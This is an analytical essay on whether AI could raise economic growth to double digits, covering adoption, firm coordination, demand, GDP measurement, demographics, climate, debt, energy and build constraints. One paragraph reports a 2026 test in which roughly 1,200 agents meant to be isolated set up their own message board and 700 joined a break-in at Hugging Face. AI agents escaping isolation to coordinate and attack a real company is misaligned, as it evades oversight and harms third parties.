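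The history of electricity and computers gives reasons to expect 20 percent rather than 60. Public power stations opened in London and New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and did not pass half until around 1920. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987, sixteen years after the first commercial microprocessor, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

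Some of the delay came from the need for other inventions. After building the motor car, engineers still had to adapt it into a tractor, then design ploughs for it to pull and wheels that could be adjusted to fit between rows of cotton or corn. Farmers also needed dealers nearby, and a farm large enough to justify a tractor needed somewhere to store its grain and a railway to take it away. A farmer in 1885 would still have seen few of the benefits thirty years later.

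In the extreme scenario, adoption rises from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years, roughly six times as fast as electric motors spread through American factories between 1900 and 1920.

AI could spread faster because it runs on computers and networks that firms already have, and people can give it instructions in ordinary language. A supplier can improve every customer's AI overnight, whereas a factory had to buy each new motor. AI can also write the software that connects it to a firm's records, which was slow and expensive work with earlier systems. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them 45 years after their invention on average, but that newer ones spread faster. Language models have so far spread faster still, although trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a company around it. Korinek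 and colleagues say that even 60 percent by 2030 would be slower than the models' recent pace.

Adoption depends on cost as well as convenience. *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (Thompson, 2026) argues that firms will hand work to AI when it costs less than a person, not when a demonstration suggests it can do the job. That cost includes setup. If adapting an AI to a task costs $200,000 and saves $2,000 a year for each worker who does the task, a firm with ten such workers needs ten years to recover its money, while a firm with a thousand needs about five weeks.

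*AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, by Lashkari, Li and colleagues, builds a model around this kind of fixed cost. It projects that 23 percent of American firms will use computer vision to automate work by 2035, but that those firms will employ 60 percent of workers. So a technology can affect most of the workforce even if most firms don't use it. General models may spread faster because one system can do many tasks with little or no extra training, although a firm still has to give it access to the right records and check that it works.

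### When adoption saves less than expected

A firm can adopt AI and still gain little. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million records of software work at 718 firms that began using AI at different times. AI assistants and agents both made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output of finished software rose less. With agents, code review slowed the work. In code review, a colleague checks a change before the firm accepts it. Reviews took longer, and reviewers made more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

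This is a weak link inside a single firm, and it means that savings measured one task at a time can overstate the total. They can also understate it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a series of steps and point out that AI is most useful when it can do several in a row, because each handover to a person takes time. They call such a run a "chain", and their evidence supports their prediction that the steps AI does in practice cluster together.

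Productivity can jump when AI becomes able to do every step in a chain of tasks. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take a person an hour, and a person needs half an hour to check AI's work each time AI hands it back. If AI does every step except the fifth, the project takes two hours of human time, one for the fifth step and one for two checks. Once AI can do the fifth step too, only one check is needed, and human time falls to half an hour. Automating that one extra step lets each worker finish four times as many projects. Such a jump would be hard to predict from the average savings in early trials.

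### Thresholds for skill and coordination

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), who all work at Google DeepMind, apply similar reasoning to whole firms to explain why AI can beat people at so many tasks while the economy has barely changed. They argue that an AI competes with organisations rather than individuals, and that it has to pass two thresholds, one for skill at tasks and one for coordination, the ability to work well with others.

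In their simplest example, work needs both coding and writing, and weakness at either one limits the result. A coder scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing, a writer scores the reverse, and each has an overall skill of only 1.8 when working alone. A team with equal numbers of both has a skill of 5. An AI that scored 3 for each task would beat either of them working alone but lose to the team. Benchmarks that compare an AI with one person at a time don't measure the team's advantage.

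Coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow. People in a larger firm can specialise more, but they also spend more time in meetings and lose information at each handover. In the example,

output per worker = skill × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

where m is the number of workers and c is how well they coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, and the last is the loss from having to coordinate, as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1 workers.

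| Coordination (c) | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (the example's coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 (the example's human coordinators) | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

More skilful AI makes a firm of any size more productive without changing the best size, whereas better coordination does change it. Once c passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker, so a single AI company could supply a whole large market at a cost that keeps falling as it grows. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little "ad hoc", and its particular numbers apply only to the example, but the threshold remains in their more general model.

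In the model, human employment falls gradually as AI gets better at tasks inside firms that employ both people and AI. But when AI gets better at coordinating, new firms with no human workers can undercut the existing ones. In one simulation, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, and then all twelve lose them at once. The slow spread of electricity is a weaker guide to this kind of change, because new firms don't have an old factory to reorganise. The model doesn't estimate how long these changes would take, though. A real all-AI firm would still need customers who trust it, as well as licences and premises in many industries, so sudden change is most plausible for purely digital products such as software.

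Current AI agents are poor at working together. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which teams of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and another in which adding agents made performance on step-by-step planning 39 to 70 percent worse. Those agents used older models, but coordination still seems to have contributed little. Noam Brown of OpenAI said in September 2026 that it accounted for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs, and that the rest came from single agents working for longer.

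Yet copies of one model have advantages over people, because they can pass on everything they know without summarising it and don't compete for promotion. Imas and colleagues also describe a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated set up their own message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test was scored, and 700 of the agents took part in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The paper rightly presents this as a failure to do the assigned work, but the incident also suggests that large groups of agents can already act together, and that getting them to do so on the task they were given may be the harder problem.

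In a note about the paper, Imas recommends tracking coordination more closely, since most benchmarks don't measure it. He expects AI to affect wages before employment or market structure.

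## Whether the output would be bought and counted in GDP

Even if firms used AI to produce several times as much, growth in real GDP would depend on whether anyone bought the extra output and on how statisticians added it up.

### Who would buy it

Workers spend most of what they earn, while rich owners of capital save much of their income. If AI shifts income from workers to owners, total spending could fall even though the economy could produce more. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas describes an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Once machines do all the fishing and picking, the workers have no wages to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners buy only 200.

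Imas also gives a numerical example. Workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive the rest and spend 20 cents, so average spending is 62 cents per extra dollar. Another $38 of spending doesn't depend on income, which makes total output 38 / (1 − 0.62), or $100. If the workers' share falls to 5 percent, average spending drops to 23.5 cents per extra dollar. Lower prices raise the spending that doesn't depend on income to $40, but output still falls to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about $52.

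This version has no investment, so whatever the owners save disappears. With the 45 percent labour share of Anthropic's extreme scenario, the same calculation would give an 18 percent slump instead of a boom. In reality, owners can use their savings to build factories and data centres, and a machine that somebody buys adds to demand just as a fish does. In *An AI economy won't need humans to provide demand*, cousin_it (2026) imagines an extreme case in which AI companies grow by trading energy and machines with each other, without any human customers.

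High saving even speeds up growth in a fully automated economy. It becomes a problem only when owners see nothing worth investing in. The danger is therefore greatest if AI is good enough to replace many workers but not good enough to make new machines very profitable. If machines earned back their cost within a year or two, as explosive growth requires, firms would have a strong reason to buy more.

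### When spending could fall short

The standard reply to the worry about demand is that central banks can cut interest rates until people spend or invest enough. In an example from *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation raises the capital share from 40 to 43 percent and increases what the economy could produce by 10 percent. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, output eventually rises by the full 10 percent. If it leaves the real interest rate unchanged, their equations imply that output ends up 7 percent below its starting level, because income moves from workers, who spend all of it, to owners, who save much of theirs. Firms expect weak sales, so they don't invest more to make up for the lost spending. Fornaro and Wolf don't predict such a slump, but they think whether it happens may depend on policy.

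Central banks would face two difficulties. At first, automation could push prices up. Firms would need fewer workers, so real wages would have to fall to keep everyone in work. Employers rarely cut nominal pay, so prices would have to rise instead, and a central bank fighting inflation might hesitate to allow that. Later, weak spending could require interest rates below zero, which savers can avoid by holding cash. When Imas adds investment to his example, the economy needs to invest more than half of its output to avoid a slump, up from 15 percent. If rates can't fall far enough to achieve that, output drops from 100 to about 37.

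Firms can't solve the problem one at a time. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but loses only a small part of the worker's former spending. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds that when owners spend their profits, the gap between each firm's interest and the shared interest narrows but doesn't close. Governments can do more. Fornaro and Wolf favour employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which support workers' incomes and hold down firms' costs. Imas prefers a national investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's state fund does from oil money.

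A slump is most likely if layoffs come faster than these policies. It could last for years, and some of the damage would outlast it because firms would have built less during it. If the economy didn't grow for three years of a decade and grew 10 percent a year in the other seven, its average growth would be about 7 percent a year.

A permanent loss requires more unusual conditions. Imas describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which people save for retirement out of their wages, so when automation lowers wages, it also shrinks the savings that pay for new capital. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below where it began. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have plenty of time to respond. Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the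 economy, though weak demand could push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. That seems right for the next 10 to 15 years.

### How statisticians add up different goods

To calculate real GDP growth, statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending, and they keep updating the weights. Suppose people buy only AI answers and haircuts. Each year the number of answers doubles and their price falls by three quarters, while the number of haircuts stays the same.

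| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 100 at $2.00 | 200 at $0.50 | 400 at $0.125 |
| Haircuts | 40 at $20.00 | 40 at $22.50 | 40 at $23.75 |
| Share of spending on AI | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Growth at the previous year's prices | – | 20% | 10% |
| Growth at the current year's prices | – | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Real GDP growth | – | 12.4% | 6.2% |

American statisticians calculate growth with both sets of prices and take the geometric mean of the two results, as shown in the last row. By this measure, growth halves in the second year although AI output is still doubling. At year 0 prices throughout, growth would have been 20 percent and then 33 percent. The same economy can therefore appear to slow down or accelerate, depending on which prices are used as weights.

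Updating them makes sense because the old price exaggerates what the extra answers are worth. Somebody who gets 400 answers at 12.5 cents each probably wouldn't have paid $2 for the last one. But under this method, a good whose price collapses soon gets little weight, unless people buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises. That hasn't happened with computing. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), the economist Avinash Collis said that information technology had stayed at around 4 to 5 percent of the economy for 40 years.

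This weighting undermines one of the more confident arguments for explosive growth. Cunningham's *Taking AGI Literally* argues that a lasting taste for human service, which some people expect, would affect who earns the income, while the output of every other good would still double each year. That may be true of the other goods, but if human services that never expanded took 90 percent of spending, doubling everything else would raise real GDP by less than 8 percent.

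The quantity of a product can grow much faster than spending on it, as is already happening with AI. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. The price of AI answers of a given quality fell by about 94 percent a year, whereas official statisticians treat declines of 20 to 30 percent as exceptional.

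Little of this growth enters GDP directly, because businesses buy much of the AI as an input to other products. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the improvement in quality had passed straight into final products, American real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025, which would still have left it in single digits. They call these figures an upper bound, and the true effect is probably far smaller, since they measure quality by benchmark scores.

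### Four hard cases

Suppose an AI proves a famous theorem and the company that owns it publishes the proof for free. National accounts treat research as investment and generally value it at cost, so GDP rises by what the company spent on computing and staff. A proof that took $10 million of computing adds more to GDP than the same proof found for $1,000. Mathematicians benefit either way, and everyone else benefits if someone later finds a use for the proof.

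*The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) explains that official GDP leaves out free AI that households use. If someone asks a free chatbot about a rash instead of paying a doctor $100, the chatbot's advice adds nothing to GDP, and GDP falls by $100 unless the patient spends the money on something else. If the advice is sound, the patient has still saved money and time.

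A drug that adds five healthy years to people's lives raises GDP by the value of its sales, minus sales of any treatments it replaces. GDP doesn't count the extra years themselves. If most of the people who live longer are retired, GDP per person may even fall, because more people share about the same output. Once the patent expires and the price collapses, the drug adds very little to GDP, even though it may be the most valuable thing AI produces.

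If two AI companies sell each other $100 billion of services and use them all up within the year, GDP stays the same, because each company's sales are the other's costs. But if they buy chips and power stations, the purchases count as investment, and new equipment adds its full value to GDP. People benefit only if they own part of the companies or the companies eventually make something for them.

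### What people say AI is worth to them

Several economists have tried to measure the benefits that GDP leaves out. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users of AI whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a payment drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that users would need an average of $124.50 a month in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. For 115 million users, the March figure comes to $172 billion a year, while worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was about $14 billion in 2025.

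A minority of users account for most of this value. The median was about $11 a month, but 12 percent of users refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for almost half of the total. The offers were also hypothetical. In an earlier study of Facebook, participants knew that the researchers would hold one in 200 of them to their choice and check that they stayed off the site, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*. The median there was $42 a month, so the typical user seems to have valued Facebook more than the typical AI user values chatbots.

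People may also refuse to give something up because they have become dependent on it, so a refusal doesn't always show that they benefit. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises the related objection that such surveys take people's preferences as given even when somebody has manipulated those preferences.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026, about 0.6 percent of American GDP. The value per user had slipped slightly since March, so the increase since then came from new users. The total rose by $67 billion in a year, so counting it in GDP would have added roughly 0.2 percentage points to growth.

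Nakamura and colleagues get a similar number from a different method. They value free content, including television and websites as well as AI, at what it costs to provide. Counting this content adds 0.22 points a year to growth between 2022 and 2025, compared with 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022. They think AI is the likely reason for the increase. Neither method captures every benefit. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) points out that some workers use AI to work shorter hours or spend more time on tasks they enjoy, and neither choice adds to output.

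### How far GDP and welfare could diverge

The benefits of free chatbots that GDP misses are far too small to hide double-digit growth. If measured US growth were 2 percent but people's true gains were equivalent to 10 percent, the benefits outside GDP would have to grow by about $2.5 trillion a year, more than 35 times the latest increase.

Better health could produce much larger gains. Suppose AI led to treatments that gave every American one more healthy year, and each such year is worth $100,000, a common figure in health economics. The total would be about $34 trillion, which is more than a year's GDP, or about 11 percent of GDP a year if spread over a decade, although most people would enjoy their extra year much later. A decade of double-digit growth would still be worth far more. If the economy grew by 10 percent a year for ten years instead of 2 percent, the extra output would total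 nearly $200 trillion, the value of almost six healthy years per person. But almost none of the gain from better health would have to appear in GDP, so people's lives could improve enormously even if GDP grew by 3 or 4 percent a year.

GDP could also grow quickly without households consuming more. It includes a data centre as builders put it up, before the data centre has done anything useful. This is one reason the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) argues that the statistics overstate AI's immediate contribution and understate its wider benefits. If investment starts at 20 percent of GDP and grows by 50 percent a year while household consumption stays the same, the economy grows by 10 percent in the first year and faster after that. After five years it has more than doubled, and about two thirds of its output goes into investment. Households would gain later if they owned the machines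 and eventually used them to make things for themselves, but that might never happen in cousin_it's economy of AI companies that grow for their own sake.

Double-digit growth in the official figures is therefore more likely to come from a boom in building machines than from what AI does for households, who may get many of its benefits almost for free.

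## Energy, ageing, climate change and conflict

A boom in building machines would happen amid ageing populations, a warming climate, heavy public debts and rivalry between governments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists cite ageing, climate change and conflict among their reasons to expect modest growth.

Some of these problems are drags, which subtract a roughly fixed amount from growth each year, as a shrinking workforce does. Others are limits, which cap how fast an economy can grow, usually because it needs something that takes years to build. To raise growth from 2 to 10 percent, AI has to add 8 percentage points, or 9 if a drag subtracts one point. But if a country can build power stations only fast enough to support 5 percent growth, better AI won't raise growth to 10 percent unless it also helps to build them faster.

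Standard forecasts already allow for most of the drags on growth. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic forecasts for the US Congress, projects in *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) that growth will average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. That forecast takes an ageing workforce and rising debt into account, so these problems add to the 8 points only if they turn out worse than CBO expects.

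### Ageing and falling birth rates

Growth in the number of workers used to add a lot to US economic growth and now adds almost nothing. The Federal Reserve's *Labor force growth, breakeven employment, and potential GDP growth* (2026), by Seth Murray and Ivan Vidangos, splits potential growth, the growth an economy can sustain, into two parts.

| Year | Points from more workers | Points from output per worker | Potential growth |
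|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.4% |
| 1975 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 1999 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3% |
| 2010 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3% |
| 2026 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 1.4% |

Murray and Vidangos call such weak labour force growth unprecedented in recent American history. By the end of 2026, the economy needs only about 5,000 new jobs a month to keep unemployment steady, compared with more than 160,000 in late 2023.

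Ageing explains only a small part of the sudden drop in labour force growth. Between 2024 and 2026, the adult population grew more slowly, mainly because net immigration fell, and this took a full percentage point off labour force growth. The share of adults who work or look for work is also shrinking as the population ages, but this subtracts only about 0.1 points a year.

Immigration may recover, but births probably won't. CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that deaths will outnumber births from 2030 and that the population will stop growing in 2056. It projects that the number of Americans aged 25 to 64 for each one aged 65 or over will fall from 2.7 now to 2.2 by 2056. CBO expects the population to grow by 0.3 percent a year over the next decade, half the rate it expected a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that this would mean 2.4 million fewer working-age Americans by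 2035. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns on public debt, notes that CBO projects economic growth will fall to 1.5 percent a year by the mid-2050s.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. It estimates an 80 percent chance of a peak this century, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. The population has already peaked in 64 countries and territories, almost all of them in Europe and East Asia, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population*.

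None of this comes close to adding the 8 percentage points that double-digit growth requires. Even if the American workforce began to grow as fast as it did in the early 1970s, when the baby boomers were starting work and more women were taking jobs, that would add only 2.7 points.

A shrinking population could also slow growth by producing fewer ideas. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what happens to standard growth models, in which people make discoveries, if the number of people keeps falling. In the simplest version, income per person levels off at

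today's income × e^(g/η)

where g is the current growth rate of income and η is the rate at which the population shrinks. If both are 1 percent a year, income stops growing at 2.7 times today's level. If ideas also get harder to find, as Bloom and his coauthors estimated, it stops only 60 to 90 percent above today's level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result.

A shrinking population affects growth very slowly, though. When ideas get harder to find, growth in this kind of model declines even with a constant population. Starting from 1 percent, Jones's equations give growth of 0.77 percent after ten years if the population stays constant and 0.70 percent if it shrinks by 1 percent a year. After 30 years, the gap is about 0.1 percentage points. Falling birth rates may matter enormously by 2150 but have little bearing on growth over the next 15 years.

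Ageing is the drag on growth that capable AI would do most to remove. If the workforce shrank by 1 percent a year, the direct loss of growth would be 0.6 percentage points if labour's share of income were 60 percent, but only 0.1 points if it were 10 percent. AI systems could also make up for missing human researchers, and Jones names AI as one possible escape from the Empty Planet. A shortage of workers also encourages automation. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that countries with faster-ageing workforces adopt more industrial robots.

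If AI can do only desk work, ageing will still hurt growth, because old people need nurses and carers, who would then be unavailable for other physical jobs that machines can't do. For now, CBO (2026) expects AI to offset only part of the problem. It lists wider use of generative AI among the forces raising growth and the slow growth of the workforce among those lowering it.

### Climate damage

Published estimates of climate damage differ by a factor of ten or more. Most studies compare hotter and cooler years within each country and imply that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1 to 3 percent. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, put the loss at over 20 percent.

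Bilal and Känzig looked at the temperature of the whole planet instead of each country's own. Events such as volcanic eruptions and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, make some years hotter or cooler than the long-term trend. Using data for 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, they tracked world output after these temperature shocks. When scaled up to 1°C of warming, the effect was a 14 percent fall in output per person after six years, with an error range of 6 to 22 percent. They argue that droughts, storms and floods depend on global conditions, especially ocean temperatures. Studies that compare countries with each other miss any damage that all of them suffer at once.

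The table converts these estimates into yearly growth, assuming the world warms by another 2°C between 2024 and 2100. It spreads the loss evenly over those 76 years.

| Estimate | Output lost by 2100 | Points of growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 1% per degree | 2% | 0.03 |
| Conventional, 3% per degree | 6% | 0.08 |
| Bilal and Känzig, low end | 29% | 0.45 |
| Bilal and Känzig, central | 53% | 1.0 |
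| Bilal and Känzig, high end | 77% | 1.9 |

The losses are relative to a world without further warming, so even a 53 percent loss doesn't mean people get poorer than today. If income would otherwise grow by 2 percent a year, a loss of that size would leave people in 2100 about twice as rich as today instead of 4.5 times as rich.

In December 2025, three researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research withdrew a well-known paper that gave a high estimate of the economic damage from climate change. *Nature* had published it in 2024, and critics later found problems in it. The researchers told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected both the economic data and the method. According to the institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the revised analysis still shows substantial damage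 by mid-century. By the time of the retraction, a network of central banks had based its climate scenarios on the paper, as the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* explains.

Bilal and Känzig's estimate has fared better, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their paper in 2026. The EDHEC Climate Institute thinks the method is a useful test of whether older studies miss damage shared across countries, but points out that a single global figure hides the differences between them. In *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, Pielke describes a 2026 replication in which a few unusual observations drove the results of this paper and two other influential ones. Critics also doubt that a brief El Niño harms the economy in the same way as an equal amount of lasting warming. Bilal and Känzig report similar results after leaving out El Niño and volcanic eruptions, but critics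 who reran the analysis found that the post-1960 results depend on El Niño. Their method also extrapolates from small, brief shocks to a large, permanent change. One point a year is therefore better treated as a pessimistic case than as a central forecast.

Fast growth could make climate damage much worse. If the world economy grew by 10 percent a year for 30 years while the energy needed per unit of output fell by 2 percent a year, the world would use as much energy in those 30 years as in about 114 years at today's rate. With the same mix of fuels, the carbon dioxide would warm the planet by roughly another 2°C by the end of that period. On Bilal and Känzig's central estimate, damage now expected by 2100 would occur within three decades and reduce growth by about 2.5 percentage points a year.

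That is close to the worst case, and it would still leave growth of more than 7 percent. It also assumes that an economy capable of building almost anything keeps burning coal. Solar panels and batteries are made in factories, so cheap machine labour should make them cheaper. But AI can speed up the construction of gas-fired power stations just as well, so governments and firms would decide which to build.

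### Public debt

CBO expects US federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP this year to 120 percent in 2036, above the record of 106 percent set in 1946. Debt would reach 175 percent by 2056, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*.

Government borrowing slows growth mainly by using savings that would otherwise pay for factories and equipment. If a third of the extra debt comes out of private investment, the country's capital stock in 2056 would be smaller by about 25 percent of a year's GDP. That is 7 percent of the stock if the stock is worth 3.5 years of output. With a capital share of 40 percent, output would be about 3 percent lower than otherwise, which means 0.1 percentage points less growth a year. A debt crisis would reduce output far more for a few years, but it wouldn't permanently lower the growth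 rate.

Whether an AI boom would reduce the federal debt relative to GDP depends on interest rates. The federal deficit, excluding interest, is 2.6 percent of GDP. If it stayed at that level while the economy grew by 10 percent a year and the government paid a real interest rate of 3 percent, debt would fall from 101 to 72 percent of GDP in ten years. But investors who could earn high returns from machines would also demand higher interest from the government. If the real interest rate rose to 10 percent too, debt would climb to 127 percent of GDP, higher than in CBO's forecast without a boom. The government would also lose revenue as income moved from wages to capital, unless it taxed capital more heavily.

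Even a pessimistic combination of drags is small compared with the 8 percentage points that AI would otherwise have to add to growth. A workforce shrinking by half a percent a year would lower growth by about 0.5 points in the long run, climate change would lower it by 1 point on Bilal and Känzig's central estimate, and debt would lower it by 0.1. AI would then have to add 9.6 points, which gives anyone who thinks it can add 8 little reason to change their mind.

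### How much energy fast growth needs

Limits are a more serious obstacle, and energy is the most general one. If energy use per unit of output falls by 2 percent a year, about the world average in the 2010s, total energy use grows two to three percentage points more slowly than the economy.

| Growth of output | Growth of energy use | Years for energy use to double | Energy use after 10 years | Energy use after 30 years |
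|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | Never | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 5% | 2.9% | 24 | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| 10% | 7.8% | 9 | 2.1 times | 9.5 times |
| 30% | 27% | 3 | 11 times | About 1,400 times |

Growth of 10 percent a year for 30 years multiplies output by about 17. Energy per unit of output falls to 55 percent of today's level over the same period, so total energy use rises to about 9.5 times today's.

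The planet has enough energy for that. People now use an average of roughly 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs more than 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so 9.5 times today's use would be less than 0.2 percent of it. Growth of 30 percent a year, however, would after 30 years require nearly a quarter of all the sunlight that reaches the land, sea and air. Explosive growth on Earth could therefore last a decade or two at most, unless output came to need far less energy.

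The practical question is how fast people can build the supply. China's energy use more than doubled between 2000 and 2010 while its economy grew by about 10 percent a year, so the second-fastest case in the table has a precedent in a very large country. The United States is a partial precedent. Its electricity generation grew by about 8 percent a year from 1950 to 1970, but its total energy use grew less than half as fast because electricity was replacing other fuels.

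Official forecasts do not include anything similar. In 2025 the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly rich countries, projected that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That would be just under 3 percent of the world's electricity, which is enough for AI to be an important industry but not for it to run an economy several times the present size.

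### How build times slow growth

Money can't immediately buy most of what a fast-growing economy needs. The table gives some recent examples, mostly from rich countries.

| Project | Typical or recent time |
|---|---|
| Data centre | 2 to 3 years |
| First TSMC chip factory in Arizona, from groundbreaking to mass production | Almost 4 years |
| Connecting a new American power plant to the grid, from request to operation | About 5 years |
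| High-voltage power line | 4 to 8 years |
| Newest American nuclear reactors, in Georgia | About 10 years |

Companies would shorten some of these times if they were under pressure to build faster. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI turned an old factory in Memphis into a huge AI data centre in 122 days, partly by bringing in its own gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. This would be harder if every company tried it at once, because they would all want the same turbines.

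Delays don't just postpone a boom. They also make it slower, because the machines that start work today come from the investment of a smaller economy several years ago. If people pay for a project at the start and it takes T years to build, the growth rate of a fully automated economy satisfies

growth = saving rate × (output / capital) × e^(−growth × T) − depreciation

Without the delay term, this is the formula for growth when machines do all the work. The table applies it to two economies that save 25 percent of output and lose 5 percent of their capital each year. One has capital worth 1.7 years of output. The other has cheaper machines, and its capital is worth 0.7 years of output.

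| Average delay | Growth with capital worth 1.7 years of output | Growth with capital worth 0.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 31% |
| 1 year | 8.5% | 23% |
| 2 years | 7.6% | 19% |
| 5 years | 5.9% | 13% |
| 10 years | 4.4% | 9% |

Build delays reduce growth more in an economy that could otherwise grow faster. A five-year delay cuts growth by about 4 percentage points in the slower economy and 18 in the faster one. Build times are therefore a much stronger objection to explosive growth than to double-digit growth. With very cheap machines, growth would exceed 10 percent even if every project took five years.

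In practice, firms pay for much of a project as the work proceeds, so the effective delay is shorter than the building time. They can also plan ahead, though in a boom they would have to order power stations for an economy far larger than the current one. Robots that worked day and night could also speed up construction.

### Chips and memory

The stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, but the supply of electricity will soon make that growth impossible to sustain. At that rate, if chips do 40 percent more calculations per unit of electricity each year, close to the recent trend, AI's electricity use grows about 2.4-fold a year. If AI now uses 1 percent of the world's electricity, it would use 10 percent in less than three years and all of it in a little over five.

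The growth in AI computing must therefore slow sharply by about 2030, but there could still be many more AI workers. If the electricity available to AI grew by only 8 percent a year and chips kept improving at their current pace, computing would still grow by about 50 percent a year, and better software would let the same chips run more workers.

Chip-making is also tightly limited. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it sold only 44 of them in 2024. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need. These firms expand cautiously because a factory costs tens of billions of dollars and the industry has repeatedly built too much just before demand fell. They have little reason to prepare for growth of 30 percent a year if they don't expect it.

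### How fast robot production could grow

The supply of robots limits growth because robots would have to do, or help with, the work that people can't do from a computer. By Dingel and Neiman's estimate, that is about 63 percent of American jobs, or roughly 100 million. If each robot could do the work of three people by working day and night, the United States would need around 35 million robots.

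If factories make 50,000 general-purpose robots for the United States in 2026 and none wear out, the time it takes to reach 35 million depends almost entirely on how fast production doubles.

| Production doubles every | 35 million robots built by |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2031 |
| 1 year | 2035 |
| 2 years | 2042 |

Industry has achieved all but the fastest of these rates with other complicated machines. American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled each year on average. Worldwide sales of electric cars doubled roughly every two years between 2015 and 2024. Industrial robots have spread much more slowly. Firms worldwide installed about 540,000 in 2024, roughly twice as many as a decade earlier.

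Raw materials shouldn't be much of a problem, since the steel, aluminium and plastic used in the world's cars each year would be enough by weight for more than a billion human-sized robots. Precision gears, motors and skilled engineers are harder to find. The bigger uncertainty is when firms will want the robots. Firms won't order millions of robots that can't yet do tasks such as loading a washing machine, so if robots become good enough only in 2030, every date in the table moves back by about four years. Even with yearly doubling, robots would then reach most physical jobs near the end of the 2030s, which is late but still in time for double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years. Growth could pick up earlier, since the first few million robots would go to the jobs where they were most valuable.

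### War, trade and cyberattacks

A war over Taiwan would threaten AI more directly than any other conflict, because factories there make around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that such a war would cost about 10 percent of world output. Spread over a decade, a loss of that size would lower growth by about one percentage point a year, and much of it would reverse as trade recovered.

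The damage to AI would last longer. If the stock of AI computing would normally grow 3.3-fold in a year, a war that stopped 90 percent of new supply would reduce that to 1.2-fold. Replacing the lost factories would take several years, and existing chips would wear out in the meantime. A war could therefore delay an AI boom by perhaps three to five years without making it less likely in the end.

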